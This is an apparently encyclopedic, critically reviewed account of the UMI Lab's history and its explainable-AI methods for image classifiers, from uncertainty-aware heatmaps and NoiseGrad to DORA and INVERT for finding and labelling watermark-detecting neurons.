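# Marina Höhne's Understandable Machine Intelligence Lab

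## The lab and the question it studies

The Understandable Machine Intelligence Lab, or UMI Lab, is a German research group in explainable AI, the field that develops methods for finding out how trained AI models arrive at their answers. Marina Höhne, a mathematician by training, founded it at the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin) in 2020 and later moved it to Potsdam. Much of the lab's work concerns neural networks that classify images.

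A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program feeds the network examples with known answers and adjusts the weights little by little until its answers are mostly right. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows, so anyone who wants to know it has to work it out afterwards. The lab builds tools for doing that.

### History, funding and people

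Höhne studied technomathematics in Aachen and Berlin, worked on prosthesis control at the company Ottobock, and finished a doctorate on explainable AI at TU Berlin in 2017, according to *Boost for Data Science in the Bioeconomy*, an announcement by ATB, the institute that later hired her. In 2019 the German Federal Ministry of Education and Research opened a funding programme for women in AI research. In BIFOLD's 2021 interview *Intelligent machines also need control*, Höhne recalls that the call came at a bad time, almost directly after a year of parental leave. She applied anyway and won two million euros over four years.

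The lab began work in February 2020 within Klaus-Robert Müller's machine learning group at TU Berlin. Its first advertisement for three doctoral positions drew twenty applications, all from men. Höhne then advertised on Twitter, where about 70,000 people read the post, and hired two women and one man. By November 2021 the lab also had four student assistants.

The ministry's money also paid for a project called Explaining 4.0, which ran from September 2020 to the end of 2024. Höhne's final accounts in *Explaining4.0* list costs of about 657,000 euros, so they presumably cover only part of the two-million-euro award.

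In July 2021, the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data (BIFOLD), the city's competence centre for AI, announced Höhne as one of its first six Junior Fellows (BIFOLD, 2021). The position came with mentoring and some extra research money.

Höhne moved to Potsdam on 1 November 2022, when the Leibniz Institute for Agricultural Engineering and Bioeconomy (ATB) put her in charge of its data science department. Through a joint appointment, she also became professor of Digital Bioeconomy at the University of Potsdam. *Zukunft wird in Brandenburg gemacht* (2022), published by the state's science ministry (Ministerium für Wissenschaft, Forschung und Kultur), gives the same date. The lab's doctoral students followed in January 2023, and ATB expected the ministry's funding for the group to last until the end of August 2024.

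The affiliations on the lab's papers changed accordingly. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the labelling method INVERT, lists Kirill Bykov, Laura Kopf and Höhne at "UMI Lab, ATB Potsdam". *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024), a paper on testing written descriptions of neurons, lists Kopf at TU Berlin and BIFOLD, and Bykov at both of those and the UMI Lab. From 2024 on, the research on neurons is therefore better described as a collaboration between Berlin and Potsdam than as the work of a single lab.

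Höhne still heads the ATB department. The institute's organisation chart of April 2026 shows her leading a group within it under the slightly different name "Understandable Machine Learning Lab" (ATB, 2026). She also remains involved with BIFOLD, which her ATB staff page, *Prof. Dr. Marina Höhne*, lists among the bodies in which she takes part.

The lab's subject matter has shifted with its move, and many of its papers from 2026 apply machine learning to agriculture. ATB's publication list includes papers on tracking the leaves of growing plants from above, predicting which microbes live in seeds, and judging the moisture of harvested produce from laser scans. It also includes a 2026 conference paper on uncertainty in explainable AI, so the older line of work continues. But two of the people who did most of the research on neurons now work elsewhere. Bykov is a postdoctoral researcher in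 Munich, according to the Explainable Machine Learning Group's *Kirill Bykov*, and Kopf is writing a doctorate at TU Berlin. Both contributed to a paper on polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts. MCML, the Munich Center for Machine Learning, lists the paper for the NeurIPS conference of December 2026.

### Höhne's case for the research

By 2021, researchers could partly explain a network's individual decisions. If a network classified a photograph as a dog, they could work out whether the nose or the ear had counted for more, and mark it in the picture. Höhne acknowledges this in the interview with BIFOLD, but says that no single method gave a holistic understanding of how a model behaves. She thinks that is not good enough for medicine or self-driving cars. "We need to know how the model behaves before we use it", she says, to keep the risk of misbehaviour small.

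A hospital that is about to buy a diagnostic network wants to know, before using it, how it will handle next year's scans, which nobody has seen. An explanation of one decision comes after the decision and concerns an image that somebody has already chosen.

Ordinary testing can meet this need as long as the test scans resemble future ones. The hospital can run the network on scans that were not in the training data and count the errors, without understanding how the network works inside. Testing works badly if the training and test data share a quirk that later patients' scans lack, because the network can rely on the quirk in both sets and score well. Höhne's case is strongest for these failures, where a good test score is misleading.

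"Holistic" still overstates what followed. The tools the group later built for looking inside networks describe single neurons or compare neurons within one layer, so they fall well short of explaining a whole model. In the final report on Explaining 4.0, Höhne states the aim more concretely as global methods that go beyond heatmaps and describe a network through the concepts it has learned. She sorts the results into three lines of research: judging the quality of explanations, the inner representations of networks, and applications in the natural sciences, especially climate research.

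The first of these lines produced Quantus, the group's most widely used software. It is a library with more than 35 measures of explanation quality and over 55,000 downloads. Researchers throughout the field need such measures because a picture or sentence about a network can look convincing and be wrong, and there is usually no right answer to check it against, as there is for a prediction.

### Neurons, representations and concepts

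The neurons of a network are arranged in layers. Each neuron combines numbers from the neurons before it and passes on the result, called its activation. We can learn little about what a neuron means from this description, in which it is one small step in a long calculation.

Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, the paper behind the lab's method for finding suspicious neurons, therefore work with a wider notion. A *neural representation* is the whole computation from the network's input to the activation of one neuron. Mathematically it is a function f: D → ℝ, where D is the set of possible inputs and ℝ the real numbers. An image goes in at one end and a single number comes out at the other, and every step in between belongs to f. The practical gain is that a researcher can study f by showing it images and reading off the numbers, without tracing the wiring. (Papers often say "neuron"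 for short even when they mean the representation.)

A convolutional neuron, a common type in image networks, returns a grid of numbers, one for each region of the image. Researchers reduce the grid to a single number by taking its average or maximum. This choice doesn't change the network, but it can affect what they see. A small detail that activates the neuron in one corner counts fully towards the maximum but may barely affect the average.

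Neurons in the first layers often respond to edges or colours, and those in the last layers to more abstract things. The final layer contains the output neurons, one for each possible answer. Their meaning is fixed by design, so the output neuron for "Siberian husky" is supposed to respond to huskies. Nobody has assigned meanings to the neurons in the middle, so researchers need methods to work out what those neurons respond to. Researchers can test these methods on the output neurons, because a method that fails to recognise the husky neuron is unlikely to do better elsewhere.

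Describing what a neuron responds to requires a set of concepts. Bykov and colleagues define a *concept* as a function c: D → {0, 1} that returns 1 if the input has some property, such as containing a dog, and 0 if it does not. In practice, human labels determine which images get a 1, and an image may have many concepts at once. A method that relies on labels can therefore describe a neuron only in terms of properties that somebody has labelled in the data.

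### Local and global explanations

A *local explanation* accounts for a network's answer to one input. It is usually a *heatmap*, a picture that marks how much each part of the input contributed to the answer. According to BIFOLD, a team led by Müller and Wojciech Samek introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, a well-known method for computing heatmaps, in 2015. The UMI Lab therefore spent its early years in one of the places where this kind of explanation was developed.

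A *global explanation* describes what a network, or one of its neurons, does across all inputs. Bykov and colleagues argue that local methods are powerful for a given image but poor at uncovering behaviour that nobody suspected. Suppose a network relies on a watermark that appears in one photograph out of five hundred. The heatmap of an image without the watermark shows no sign of it, and an analyst who does not know about the watermark has no reason to pick an image that contains it.

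A method called SpRAy gets around this while keeping the heatmaps. It computes them for a whole dataset and sorts them into clusters, which a person then inspects. SpRAy has found real faults, but according to Bykov and colleagues, it takes a lot of human work and may miss a feature that changes shape or position from image to image. The difference between local and global explanations is therefore partly one of effort, since enough local explanations can add up to something global.

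The oldest way to explain a neuron directly is *activation maximisation*, which means describing the neuron by the inputs that activate it most. It has two versions.

- With found images, the researcher runs a dataset through the network and keeps the images with the highest activations. These are real photographs and easy to read, but a neuron that responds to something absent from the dataset will go unrecognised.
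- With generated images, a program starts from an arbitrary image and changes it step by step so that the activation rises. No dataset is necessary. The results tend to look strange, and early versions were full of noise that excited the neuron and meant nothing to a human viewer. A later technique, feature visualisation, reduces the noise by building the image out of wave patterns instead of separate pixels, and by shifting, rotating or rescaling it at random before each step.

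In both versions, the last step is for a person to look at the images and guess what they have in common, which is slow for a layer with hundreds of neurons. Kopf and colleagues also worry that the most activating images, which come from the extreme end of a neuron's range, may not be typical of what it does the rest of the time.

### Spurious correlations and "Clever Hans"

An example from the DORA paper shows how such images can reveal faults in a network. Bykov and colleagues took ResNet18, a standard image classifier, and recorded the activation of its "Siberian husky" output on the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The image with the highest activation belonged to a different class, "dogsled", but that confusion is understandable because the image showed several dogs. The output was also high for pictures with a snowy background, which suggests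 that the network treats snow by itself as evidence for a husky.

If so, this is a *spurious correlation*, a pattern that goes with the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Huskies often stand in snow, so a network that uses the snow will do well on most husky photographs but worse on a husky in a living room. Bykov and colleagues cite earlier research in which networks picked up on watermarks in photo collections, coloured plasters in pictures of skin cancer, and small marker tokens in the images of a pneumonia dataset.

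Researchers call this the *Clever Hans* effect, after a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to small, unconscious movements of the people asking the questions. Sebastian Lapuschkin, with Müller, Samek and others, introduced the name to the neural network literature in a 2019 article. In the DORA paper, the term refers to artefacts that get into the data by accident and go unnoticed. If an attacker plants the artefact, the result is a backdoor.

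### Measuring how well a neuron detects a concept

Looking at a few images suggests that a neuron responds to snow, but researchers need a number to say how strongly it responds and to compare "snow" with "husky" as a description. The lab's papers on labelling and testing neurons mostly use the *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the probability that the neuron responds more strongly to a random input with the concept than to a random input without it.

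To compute it on a dataset, Bykov and colleagues form every possible pair of an input with the concept and an input without it, and count:

AUC = (pairs in which the input with the concept has the higher activation) ÷ (all pairs)

Say a neuron has activations of 3 and 5 on two images with a dog, and of 1, 2 and 4 on three images without one. That makes 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. The 3 is higher than the 1 and the 2 but not the 4, which gives two pairs in the right order. The 5 is higher than all three, which adds three more. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

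An AUC of 1 means that every image with the concept ranks above every image without it, while a neuron unrelated to the concept would get 0.5 by chance. Values well below 0.5 are also informative, because they mean the neuron responds less when the concept is present. The AUC depends only on the order of the activations, so it would still be 0.83 if the 5 in the example were 500. This limits the effect of a few extreme activations, but it also means the AUC doesn't measure how large the difference in activation is.

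A high AUC can also be misleading when the concept is rare. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images, 50 for each of 1,000 classes. If a neuron has an AUC of 0.98 for "Siberian husky", about 1,000 of the 49,950 other images still rank above a husky image on average. The AUC is the same whether those images show other dogs or snow.

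## Explanations that show their uncertainty, from 2020

Training normally leaves a network with one fixed set of weights, so a method for computing heatmaps gives one heatmap per image. The colours show how much each pixel counted, but not how reliable the heatmap is. In its earliest papers, the lab tried to add this information.

In *How Much Can I Trust You?*, Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020) give the example of a photograph of a castle, which VGG16, a standard image classifier, recognised correctly. They computed a heatmap with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the network's output score back through the layers, giving each neuron a share in proportion to its contribution, until the whole score is distributed over the pixels. Pixels that support the answer get positive relevance (red), and pixels that count against it get negative relevance (blue). The castle came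 out red, but so did a gas lamppost. From this heatmap alone, we cannot tell whether the network uses lampposts to recognise castles or whether the red patch is an accident of its particular weights.

### Many networks instead of one

Many different sets of weights can fit the same training data about equally well. A *Bayesian neural network* therefore has a probability distribution over its weights W instead of one fixed value for each. Bayes' rule gives this distribution, the posterior:

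p(W | data) = p(data | W) · p(W) ÷ p(data)

Here p(W) is how plausible the weights were before training, and p(data | W) is how well a network with those weights predicts the training answers. Computing p(data) means averaging p(data | W) over every possible setting of the weights. This is infeasible for a large network, so researchers have to approximate the posterior.

The lab mostly used an approximation that takes little computation and is based on dropout, a common training technique that switches off a random selection of neurons at each step. Dropout normally stops when training ends. If it stays on, every run uses a slightly different network, and Gal and Ghahramani showed in 2016 that one can treat these networks as approximate draws from a posterior. The method works on any network with dropout layers, without retraining.

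The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a network at random by running the trained one with dropout switched on.
2. Compute a heatmap of the image from that network.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. For each pixel, sort the 100 relevance values and read off a percentile.

If a pixel's 5th percentile is positive, the pixel has positive relevance in about 95% of the heatmaps. In the castle picture, the castle is still red at the 5th percentile, while the lamppost has turned blue. The lamppost's relevance therefore depends on which network one samples. The 50th percentile looks almost the same as the ordinary heatmap.

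To test whether the cautious maps are also more accurate, Bykov and colleagues replaced pixels with random values, starting with those each map rated most relevant, and measured how quickly the network's score for the right answer fell. On 1,000 handwritten digits and 300 ImageNet photographs, the score fell faster with the 5th percentile than with standard LRP for roughly the first 12% of pixels, so the cautious map was better at picking out the most important pixels. The low percentiles were worse at finding pixels of moderate importance.

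### Average, union and intersection

The lab developed the idea further in a preprint, *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2021), and a journal version followed four years later.

A natural way to summarise 100 heatmaps is to average them. But a Bayesian network's prediction is itself an average over many networks, and it isn't obvious that the average heatmap explains the average prediction. The paper proves that it does if the explanation method is *linear* and does not otherwise depend on the weights. For a method T and networks f with random weights W:

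T(average of f) = average of T(f)

The simplest case is the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so the average of the networks' gradients equals the gradient of their average output. The result also holds for integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and for the basic form of LRP in networks with a common type of neuron (ReLU). This saves a lot of memory, because a computer can process the networks one at a time instead of holding all 100 at once. The proof doesn't cover LRP-CMP, the mixture of LRP rules used for the paper's ImageNet heatmaps.

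Averaging the heatmaps hides where they disagree, so the paper keeps the percentiles of each pixel's relevance. It calls the map of 5th percentiles the *intersection* map and the map of 95th percentiles the *union* map. A pixel with positive relevance in 97 of 100 heatmaps is positive on both maps, while one with positive relevance in 60 is positive only on the union map. For a photograph of a cat, the intersection map shows the eyes and nose. The ordinary heatmap covers nearly the whole cat except the whiskers, which the union map adds.

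In the journal version of *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2025) compared the heatmaps on handwritten digits pasted onto random photographs. The photograph is irrelevant to the right answer, so a good heatmap should mark the digit. With dropout, 99% of the positive relevance in the intersection map lay on the digit, compared with 92% in the ordinary heatmap and 87% in the union map.

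The intersection map did less well with the Laplace approximation, which approximates the posterior with a bell curve around the trained weights. Its share fell to 78%, below the ordinary heatmap's 85%, and varied greatly from image to image. The reliability of a "cautious" map therefore depends on how the networks are drawn.

The paper also reports an AUC, here the probability that a pixel on the digit has higher relevance than a pixel off it. With dropout, the union map scored 0.86, the ordinary heatmap 0.53 and the intersection map 0.17. The paper concludes that the union map covers the object better. But the intersection map's score is far below chance, which suggests that part of the union map's advantage may come from how much relevance varies on the digit. If it varies a lot there and stays near zero elsewhere, high percentiles will rank the digit above the background and low percentiles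 will rank it below.

### Which map a pathologist would want

The medical example uses 22,302 image patches from 200 lung cancer cases at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Bykov and colleagues trained a network to separate cancer from other tissue, which it did with 87% accuracy. Pathologists had marked the individual cancer cells in some of the cancer patches, so the researchers could check whether the heatmaps pointed to them.

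A pathologist who wants to see the strongest evidence first would start with the intersection map. The union map is better suited to screening, where the worst mistake is to miss a tiny tumour, because it includes everything that counted as evidence in even a few of the sampled networks. The measurements fit this second use, since the AUC for finding marked cells rose from 0.60 at the 1st percentile to 0.72 at the 99th, compared with 0.65 for the ordinary heatmap. Results varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of about 0.17. The paper predicts faster diagnosis and fewer oversights, but it includes no tests of the maps with pathologists.

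The intersection map can also include features that a network is wrong to use. In another experiment, a network trained to recognise horses relied on a photographer's watermark, and the watermark appeared even on the intersection map because all the sampled networks had learned from the same flawed pictures. Their agreement helps confirm that the fault is real and not a glitch in the heatmap, but it is not evidence that the network is right to use the feature.

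### Do the heatmaps show different strategies?

Percentiles lose information about which pixels go together. Suppose half the sampled networks rely on a cat's ears and the other half on its tail. The union map would show both and the intersection map would show neither, so a reader would not learn that there were two groups.

The lab therefore sorted the heatmaps into clusters with SpRAy. Earlier researchers had used SpRAy on heatmaps of many different images, but the lab used it on heatmaps of a single image, a picture of trousers from a collection of clothing photographs. The heatmaps fell into seven clusters, each with its own average heatmap, and the lab measured a cluster's importance by its share of the heatmaps.

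Bykov and colleagues concluded from this in their 2021 preprint that Bayesian networks "implicitly employ multiple heterogeneous prediction strategies", and they treated each cluster as one mode, or peak, of the posterior. By 2025 they no longer assumed that clusters correspond to such peaks and described the clustering as exploratory, though the introduction still contains the older sentence. The cautious version is more convincing, because a clustering program can also divide a smooth spread of heatmaps into groups, and with dropout all the sampled networks are variations on a single trained one.

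Grinwald, Bykov and colleagues (2023) studied diversity inside the networks in *Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks*. They generated images that strongly activate neurons in the sampled networks and trained a distance measure to quantify how much these images differ. Networks with more diverse features tended to make less certain predictions. The paper is an early step in the lab's shift in focus from single predictions to neurons.

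More fundamentally, the approximations may not deserve the name "Bayesian". Pituk (2025), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave like Bayesian Models?*, found that several common ones, including Laplace, forget old data when they learn from new data and break other rules that Bayesian methods should obey. This matters most for networks that keep learning, which the lab's do not. Still, the safest reading of "95%" on these maps is as a share of the sampled networks, not as the probability that a pixel matters.

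Outside the lab, Clare, Sonnewald and colleagues used the 2020 method to study ocean circulation in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022). Their network had only eight input features, and they trained it as a Bayesian network from the start instead of adding dropout afterwards. They drew networks from it, applied LRP to each and mapped the percentiles, then compared the results with a second explanation method and with what they would expect from physics. Oceanographers can make that last check because they have a theory of how currents behave, while nobody has a comparable theory of what makes a photograph look like a castle.

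### NoiseGrad

The lab also used random weights to make heatmaps cleaner. Heatmaps based on gradients are often speckled, because the gradient of a deep network can change abruptly between almost identical images. SmoothGrad, a method from 2017, reduces the speckle by averaging the heatmaps of several copies of the image, each with random noise added.

In *NoiseGrad* (2021, presented at the AAAI conference in 2022), Bykov, Hedström and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad works best with enough noise to push images across the network's decision boundary, where its answer changes. They suspected that the method gets its clearest signal near this boundary. If so, one could move the boundary by changing the network's weights instead of adding noise to the image.

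Let E(x, W) be the heatmap of image x from a network with weights W, and let Ŵ be the trained weights. The paper compares three methods:

- SmoothGrad averages E(x + ξ, Ŵ), where ξ is random noise centred on 0.
- NoiseGrad averages E(x, Ŵ · η), where η is random noise centred on 1, with a separate value for each weight.
- FusionGrad averages E(x + ξ, Ŵ · η), so it changes both the image and the weights.

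Written out for M noisy networks, NoiseGrad is:

E_NG(x) = (1/M) · Σᵢ E(x, Ŵ · ηᵢ), with ηᵢ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation σ

If σ is 0.2, a weight of 0.5 usually ends up between 0.4 and 0.6. Larger weights change more, and a weight of zero stays at zero.

Too little noise has no effect, and too much destroys the network. The paper's rule of thumb is to raise the noise level σ until the network's accuracy advantage over guessing has shrunk by about 5%. For example, if a network has 90% accuracy on ten equally common classes, guessing would give 10%, so its advantage is 80 percentage points and σ should lower its accuracy to about 86%. In tests on several networks, heatmaps generally improved as σ rose to about this point and got worse beyond it. FusionGrad uses less of each kind of noise, and ten noisy images and ten noisy networks are enough.

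### How much better are the heatmaps?

The main test again used digits pasted on photographs, with 256 images and a small classifier called ResNet-9. Bykov and colleagues scored the heatmaps on four measures. *Localisation* measures how much of a square around the digit the most relevant pixels fill. *Faithfulness* is the correlation between the relevance of a group of pixels and the drop in the network's score when those pixels are blacked out. *Sensitivity* is the largest change in the heatmap after small changes to the image. *Sparseness* is higher when relevance is concentrated in few pixels.

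| Method | Localisation | Faithfulness | Sensitivity (lower is better) | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient heatmap | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.076 | 0.63 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.059 | 0.53 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.022 | 0.58 |
| FusionGrad | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.015 | 0.57 |

Most of the gain in localisation comes from adding noise of any kind, since SmoothGrad already achieves nearly all of it. The improvement in faithfulness is tiny compared with the variation between images (standard deviation about 0.15). Faithfulness is the score that comes closest to measuring whether the heatmap describes what the network does, so the claim of a significantly better explanation rests on a small effect.

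Sensitivity improves much more, with FusionGrad's value a fifth of the plain heatmap's. Some of this improvement is expected from averaging, and a heatmap that never changed would get a perfect score. The plain heatmap is still the sparsest because noise spreads relevance over more pixels.

The appendix further weakens the case against SmoothGrad. When the researchers tuned the noise for each method instead of using the rules of thumb, SmoothGrad could rank pixels about as well as NoiseGrad, though less consistently. Unlike SmoothGrad, NoiseGrad can also help with activation maximisation, where there is no input image to add noise to. It does this by searching for an image that activates a neuron in many noisy networks at once. The resulting pictures look more vivid, but the main evidence is a visual comparison.

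NoiseGrad is also a poor guide to uncertainty. Its appendix describes the noise as a "quite crude" Laplace approximation, and the 2025 journal paper says it is not tied to a Bayesian posterior. Every weight gets the same relative amount of noise, however firmly the training data determine its value, and the 5% rule is designed to produce slightly damaged networks. The method also returns only the average heatmap, so users cannot see how much the individual heatmaps differed.

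The researchers computed the four scores with Quantus, the lab's library of quality measures, which Anna Hedström and others published in 2022. A shared library makes such comparisons easier to repeat, but researchers still have to choose the settings. In this test, they blacked out 32 pixels at a time and drew a square around the digit instead of following its outline. Other choices could give different winners. ATB's publication list includes a 2024 workshop paper on this problem by Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, *From Flexibility to Manipulation*.

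### Uncertainty as an early warning

The methods so far need many heatmaps to find out whether one is reliable. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, try to predict this before computing any explanation. They measure uncertainty by how much the predictions of sampled models differ for an input, which takes little compute. The system explains inputs with low uncertainty. For the rest, it either skips the explanation or switches to a more thorough method that needs more compute.

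The savings follow from a short formula. If an uncertainty estimate takes m runs of the model, an explanation takes d runs, and the system skips a share ν of the inputs, the cost relative to explaining everything is:

q = m/d + (1 − ν)

LIME, a popular explanation method, needs 5,000 runs per input in these experiments, while dropout needs 50. Running dropout on every input and LIME on only half therefore takes 0.01 + 0.5 = 0.51 of the original number of runs. Skipping half at random would save just as much, so the gate is useful only if it skips the right half.

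Mikriukov and colleagues added noise to the inputs and checked whether the explanation still ranked the features in the same order. They tested a random forest (a model made of many decision trees) on tables of data about wine, beans and rice. After the gate removed the most uncertain half of the explanations, 99.6% of the rest were stable for beans and 100% for rice, but only 73.5% for wine. The gate also removed about four in ten of the stable explanations in each dataset.

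With LIME and a small neural network, gating on the wine data slightly lowered average stability, from 0.747 to 0.725. The paper describes stability as near-constant and attributes the weak result to noise in the data, since wine ratings are subjective and the model is almost equally uncertain everywhere. In a separate analysis without the gate, the link between high uncertainty and unstable explanations was weaker on a small dataset about bacterial proteins. It was also weaker when the researchers shuffled feature values between inputs instead of adding noise.

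A further test suggests that explanations are more faithful when uncertainty is low. Removing the features that an explanation ranked highest changed the model's output more for inputs with low uncertainty than for those with high uncertainty. However, the researchers measured the change in log-odds, a scale on which confident predictions can drop further, and this may account for some of the difference.

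The evidence for images is thinner. As the researchers added more noise to photographs of tomato leaves, average uncertainty rose and average heatmap stability fell at every step, a perfect negative correlation (−1). But added noise would normally have both effects, so this doesn't establish that the gate can pick out the individual leaves with fragile heatmaps. The researchers also measured only what happens when the system skips uncertain inputs. They didn't test the more ambitious use of the gate, which is to pass those inputs to a more computationally intensive method that might explain them better. A doctor with an unclear scan would need that better explanation.

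## Finding and labelling neurons that detect unwanted features, 2022 to 2023

ResNet18, the image classifier from the husky example, has a layer of 512 neurons directly before its outputs. One of them, neuron 154, responds strongly to Chinese characters. None of ImageNet's 1,000 classes involves Chinese writing, but some of the training photographs carry Chinese watermarks, and the network learned to detect them. The lab found the neuron in 2022 with DORA, which searches a layer for unusual neurons without a dataset. In 2023 the lab used the same neuron to try out INVERT, which labels neurons with concepts.

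### How DORA compares neurons

In the DORA paper, Bykov and colleagues use a neuron in CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, to show how dataset images can mislead. Images generated to activate this neuron show Star Wars motifs. ImageNet has no Star Wars pictures, so the ImageNet photographs that activate the neuron most strongly give the wrong idea of what it does. Outsiders can't check CLIP's training images because OpenAI has not published them.

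DORA therefore relies on generated images:

1. For every neuron in a layer, generate a few images that activate it strongly.
2. Feed these images to the network and record the average activation of the neurons in the layer. Each neuron now has a vector, a list of numbers that describes how the layer responds to that neuron's images.
3. Measure the angle between the vectors of every two neurons.
4. Run an outlier detection program to flag neurons that are far from the rest.

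The last step is based on the idea that most neurons in an image classifier detect things that help with the task, such as fur or wheels, so a neuron that has learned to detect something unrelated to the task should differ from the rest.

The distance between two neurons, whose vectors form an angle θ, is:

d = √(1 − cos θ) ÷ √2

The distance is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they point in opposite directions. The *pairwise* version uses only two neurons' responses to their own and each other's images. Suppose neuron A's images activate A at 4 and B at 3, while B's images activate A at 3 and B at 4. The vectors are (4, 3) for A and (3, 4) for B, and their cosine is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. The distance is √0.04 ÷ √2, or about 0.14. If each neuron responds only to its own images, with vectors (5, 0) and (0, 5), the cosine is 0 and the distance is about 0.71.

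The *layer-wise* version applies the same formula to longer vectors, with one number for every neuron in the layer. Two neurons are then close if the whole layer responds similarly to their images.

Researchers who do have data can use real photographs instead of generated images, which also lets them investigate why two neurons came out as similar. In ResNet18, the outputs for "broom" and "safe" were surprisingly similar, and the photographs that strongly activated both had only one visible thing in common, a watermark.

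### A test with planted digits

To test whether the distance can identify unusual neurons, Bykov and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on 200 classes of photographs and 10 classes of handwritten digits. They then gave five outlier detection programs only the distances between the 210 output neurons. Each score below is an AUC, which here is the probability that a program rates a digit neuron as more unusual than a photograph neuron. The comparison method, Pearson distance, measures how closely two neurons' activations correlate on real images.

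| Distance | Average of five detectors | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation (needs data) | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| DORA, pairwise | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| DORA, layer-wise | 0.76 | 0.87 |

The second column matters because the lab later used the layer-wise distance with local outlier factor, a program that flags points in sparser surroundings than their neighbours. That combination did well, while Pearson distance was barely better than chance with the same program. But on average the layer-wise distance did slightly worse than Pearson, which got a perfect score with one of the other programs. So the results depend at least as much on the program as on the distance.

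The planted neurons were also fairly easy to spot, because white digits on a black background look nothing like photographs, and the images generated for the digit classes looked different too. A watermark detector is harder to spot because watermarks appear on top of ordinary photographs.

### Neuron 154 and its relatives

For ResNet18, Bykov and colleagues generated five images per neuron and had the program flag roughly the most unusual 1% of the 512 neurons. They report five outliers but list six, including neuron 154, whose generated images were full of strokes that resemble Chinese characters.

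To test this impression, the researchers copied 998 ImageNet photographs and added seven random Chinese characters at a random position in each copy. Neuron 154 separated the copies from the originals with an AUC of 0.94, the highest in the layer. The characters formed no meaningful words, so the neuron must respond to the look of the script rather than to a particular phrase. Several of its nearest neighbours by DORA's distance were also sensitive to the characters, although the program had not flagged them. An analyst can therefore use an outlier to find a group of affected neurons.

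Using the same procedure, the researchers found Chinese-character detectors in two other ImageNet classifiers, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121. In DenseNet121, they also found neuron 427, which responds to Latin text, but only after they raised the share of flagged neurons from 1% (the first ten outliers) to 3.5%.

Neuron 427 is also the best evidence that such detectors can survive retraining for a different task. Companies and researchers often take a network trained on ImageNet and continue training it for another job. Bykov and colleagues did this with DenseNet121 on a large collection of chest X-rays, updating every weight, and the neuron's AUC for Latin text fell only from 0.84 to 0.81. A text detector may be useful for recognising book jackets, but on an X-ray it could pick up labels that have nothing to do with the patient's lungs. The experiment shows that the detector remains available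 to the retrained network, but not that the network bases any diagnosis on text.

### What DORA misses

The program finds outlier neurons, but someone still has to look at the images and decide which outliers are unwanted. In CLIP, it flagged six of 2,048 neurons. The most unusual one responded to white backgrounds, and the other five seemed to detect rare but natural things, so Bykov and colleagues could not call them undesirable. They did find a group of CLIP neurons that respond to pornographic content, but they found it by browsing a map of the layer, not by using the program.

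DORA can also miss an unwanted feature that many neurons in a layer have learned, because none of those neurons is then unusual. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) found that this is a realistic concern. They added watermarks in four scripts to photographs and measured how 20 ImageNet classifiers reacted. Earlier research had linked Chinese watermarks mainly to the class "carton", but they also affected "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". In GoogLeNet, 285 of the 1,000 outputs were sensitive to Chinese characters. With more than a quarter of the layer affected, these outputs would be hard to detect as outliers.

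Comparing the scripts also helped to separate faults from legitimate skills. The output classes most sensitive to Latin letters included "web site" and "book jacket", where one would expect text, but those most sensitive to Chinese characters had no natural connection to writing.

In the same paper, Bykov and colleagues tested a simple remedy for people who reuse a network. They kept the inner layers of DenseNet161 fixed and trained a new final layer to sort pictures into 256 categories, leaving out the neurons most sensitive to Chinese characters. Leaving out the most sensitive 0.5% already made the new outputs much less dependent on watermarks, and leaving out up to 10% had no significant effect on accuracy. The remedy takes little work, but it works only for a known fault, because ranking the neurons requires test images with watermarks.

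A third method from 2023 looks for suspicious pairs of neurons instead of single outliers. In *Finding Spurious Correlations with Function-Semantic Contrast Analysis*, Bykov, Kopf and Höhne (2023) compare how similarly two neurons behave with how close their classes are in meaning. The neurons for "husky" and "malamute" should behave alike because the dogs look alike. If the neurons for "broom" and "safe" behave alike, the similarity probably comes from something other than the objects themselves.

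Bykov and colleagues point out in the INVERT paper that generated images can be manipulated to mislead, which is a further reason not to rely on them alone.

### How INVERT finds a label

In DORA's last step, a person looks at strange pictures to work out what a flagged neuron detects. INVERT (short for Inverse Recognition) automates this step but needs labelled images. It takes a neuron and searches for the concept that the neuron detects best, as measured by the AUC. This reverses the usual process of training a network to detect a given concept.

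INVERT can combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. For example, a neuron might respond to both dogs and llamas, so "dog OR llama" describes it better than either word alone. The lab mostly used the ImageNet validation images with their 1,000 classes, plus 473 broader categories such as "truck" from WordNet, a database that sorts English words by meaning.

INVERT uses *beam search* because trying every combination would take far too long. The concepts and their negations give 2,946 starting points, and a formula of three concepts can be written in about 100 billion ways, counting those that differ only in order. INVERT scores all the starting points and keeps the best few, say three. It then joins each of these to every concept and every negation, once with AND and once with OR, which gives 3 × 2,946 × 2 = 17,676 new formulas. It again keeps the best three and repeats this until the formula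 has the chosen length. For three concepts, it scores about 38,000 formulas in total.

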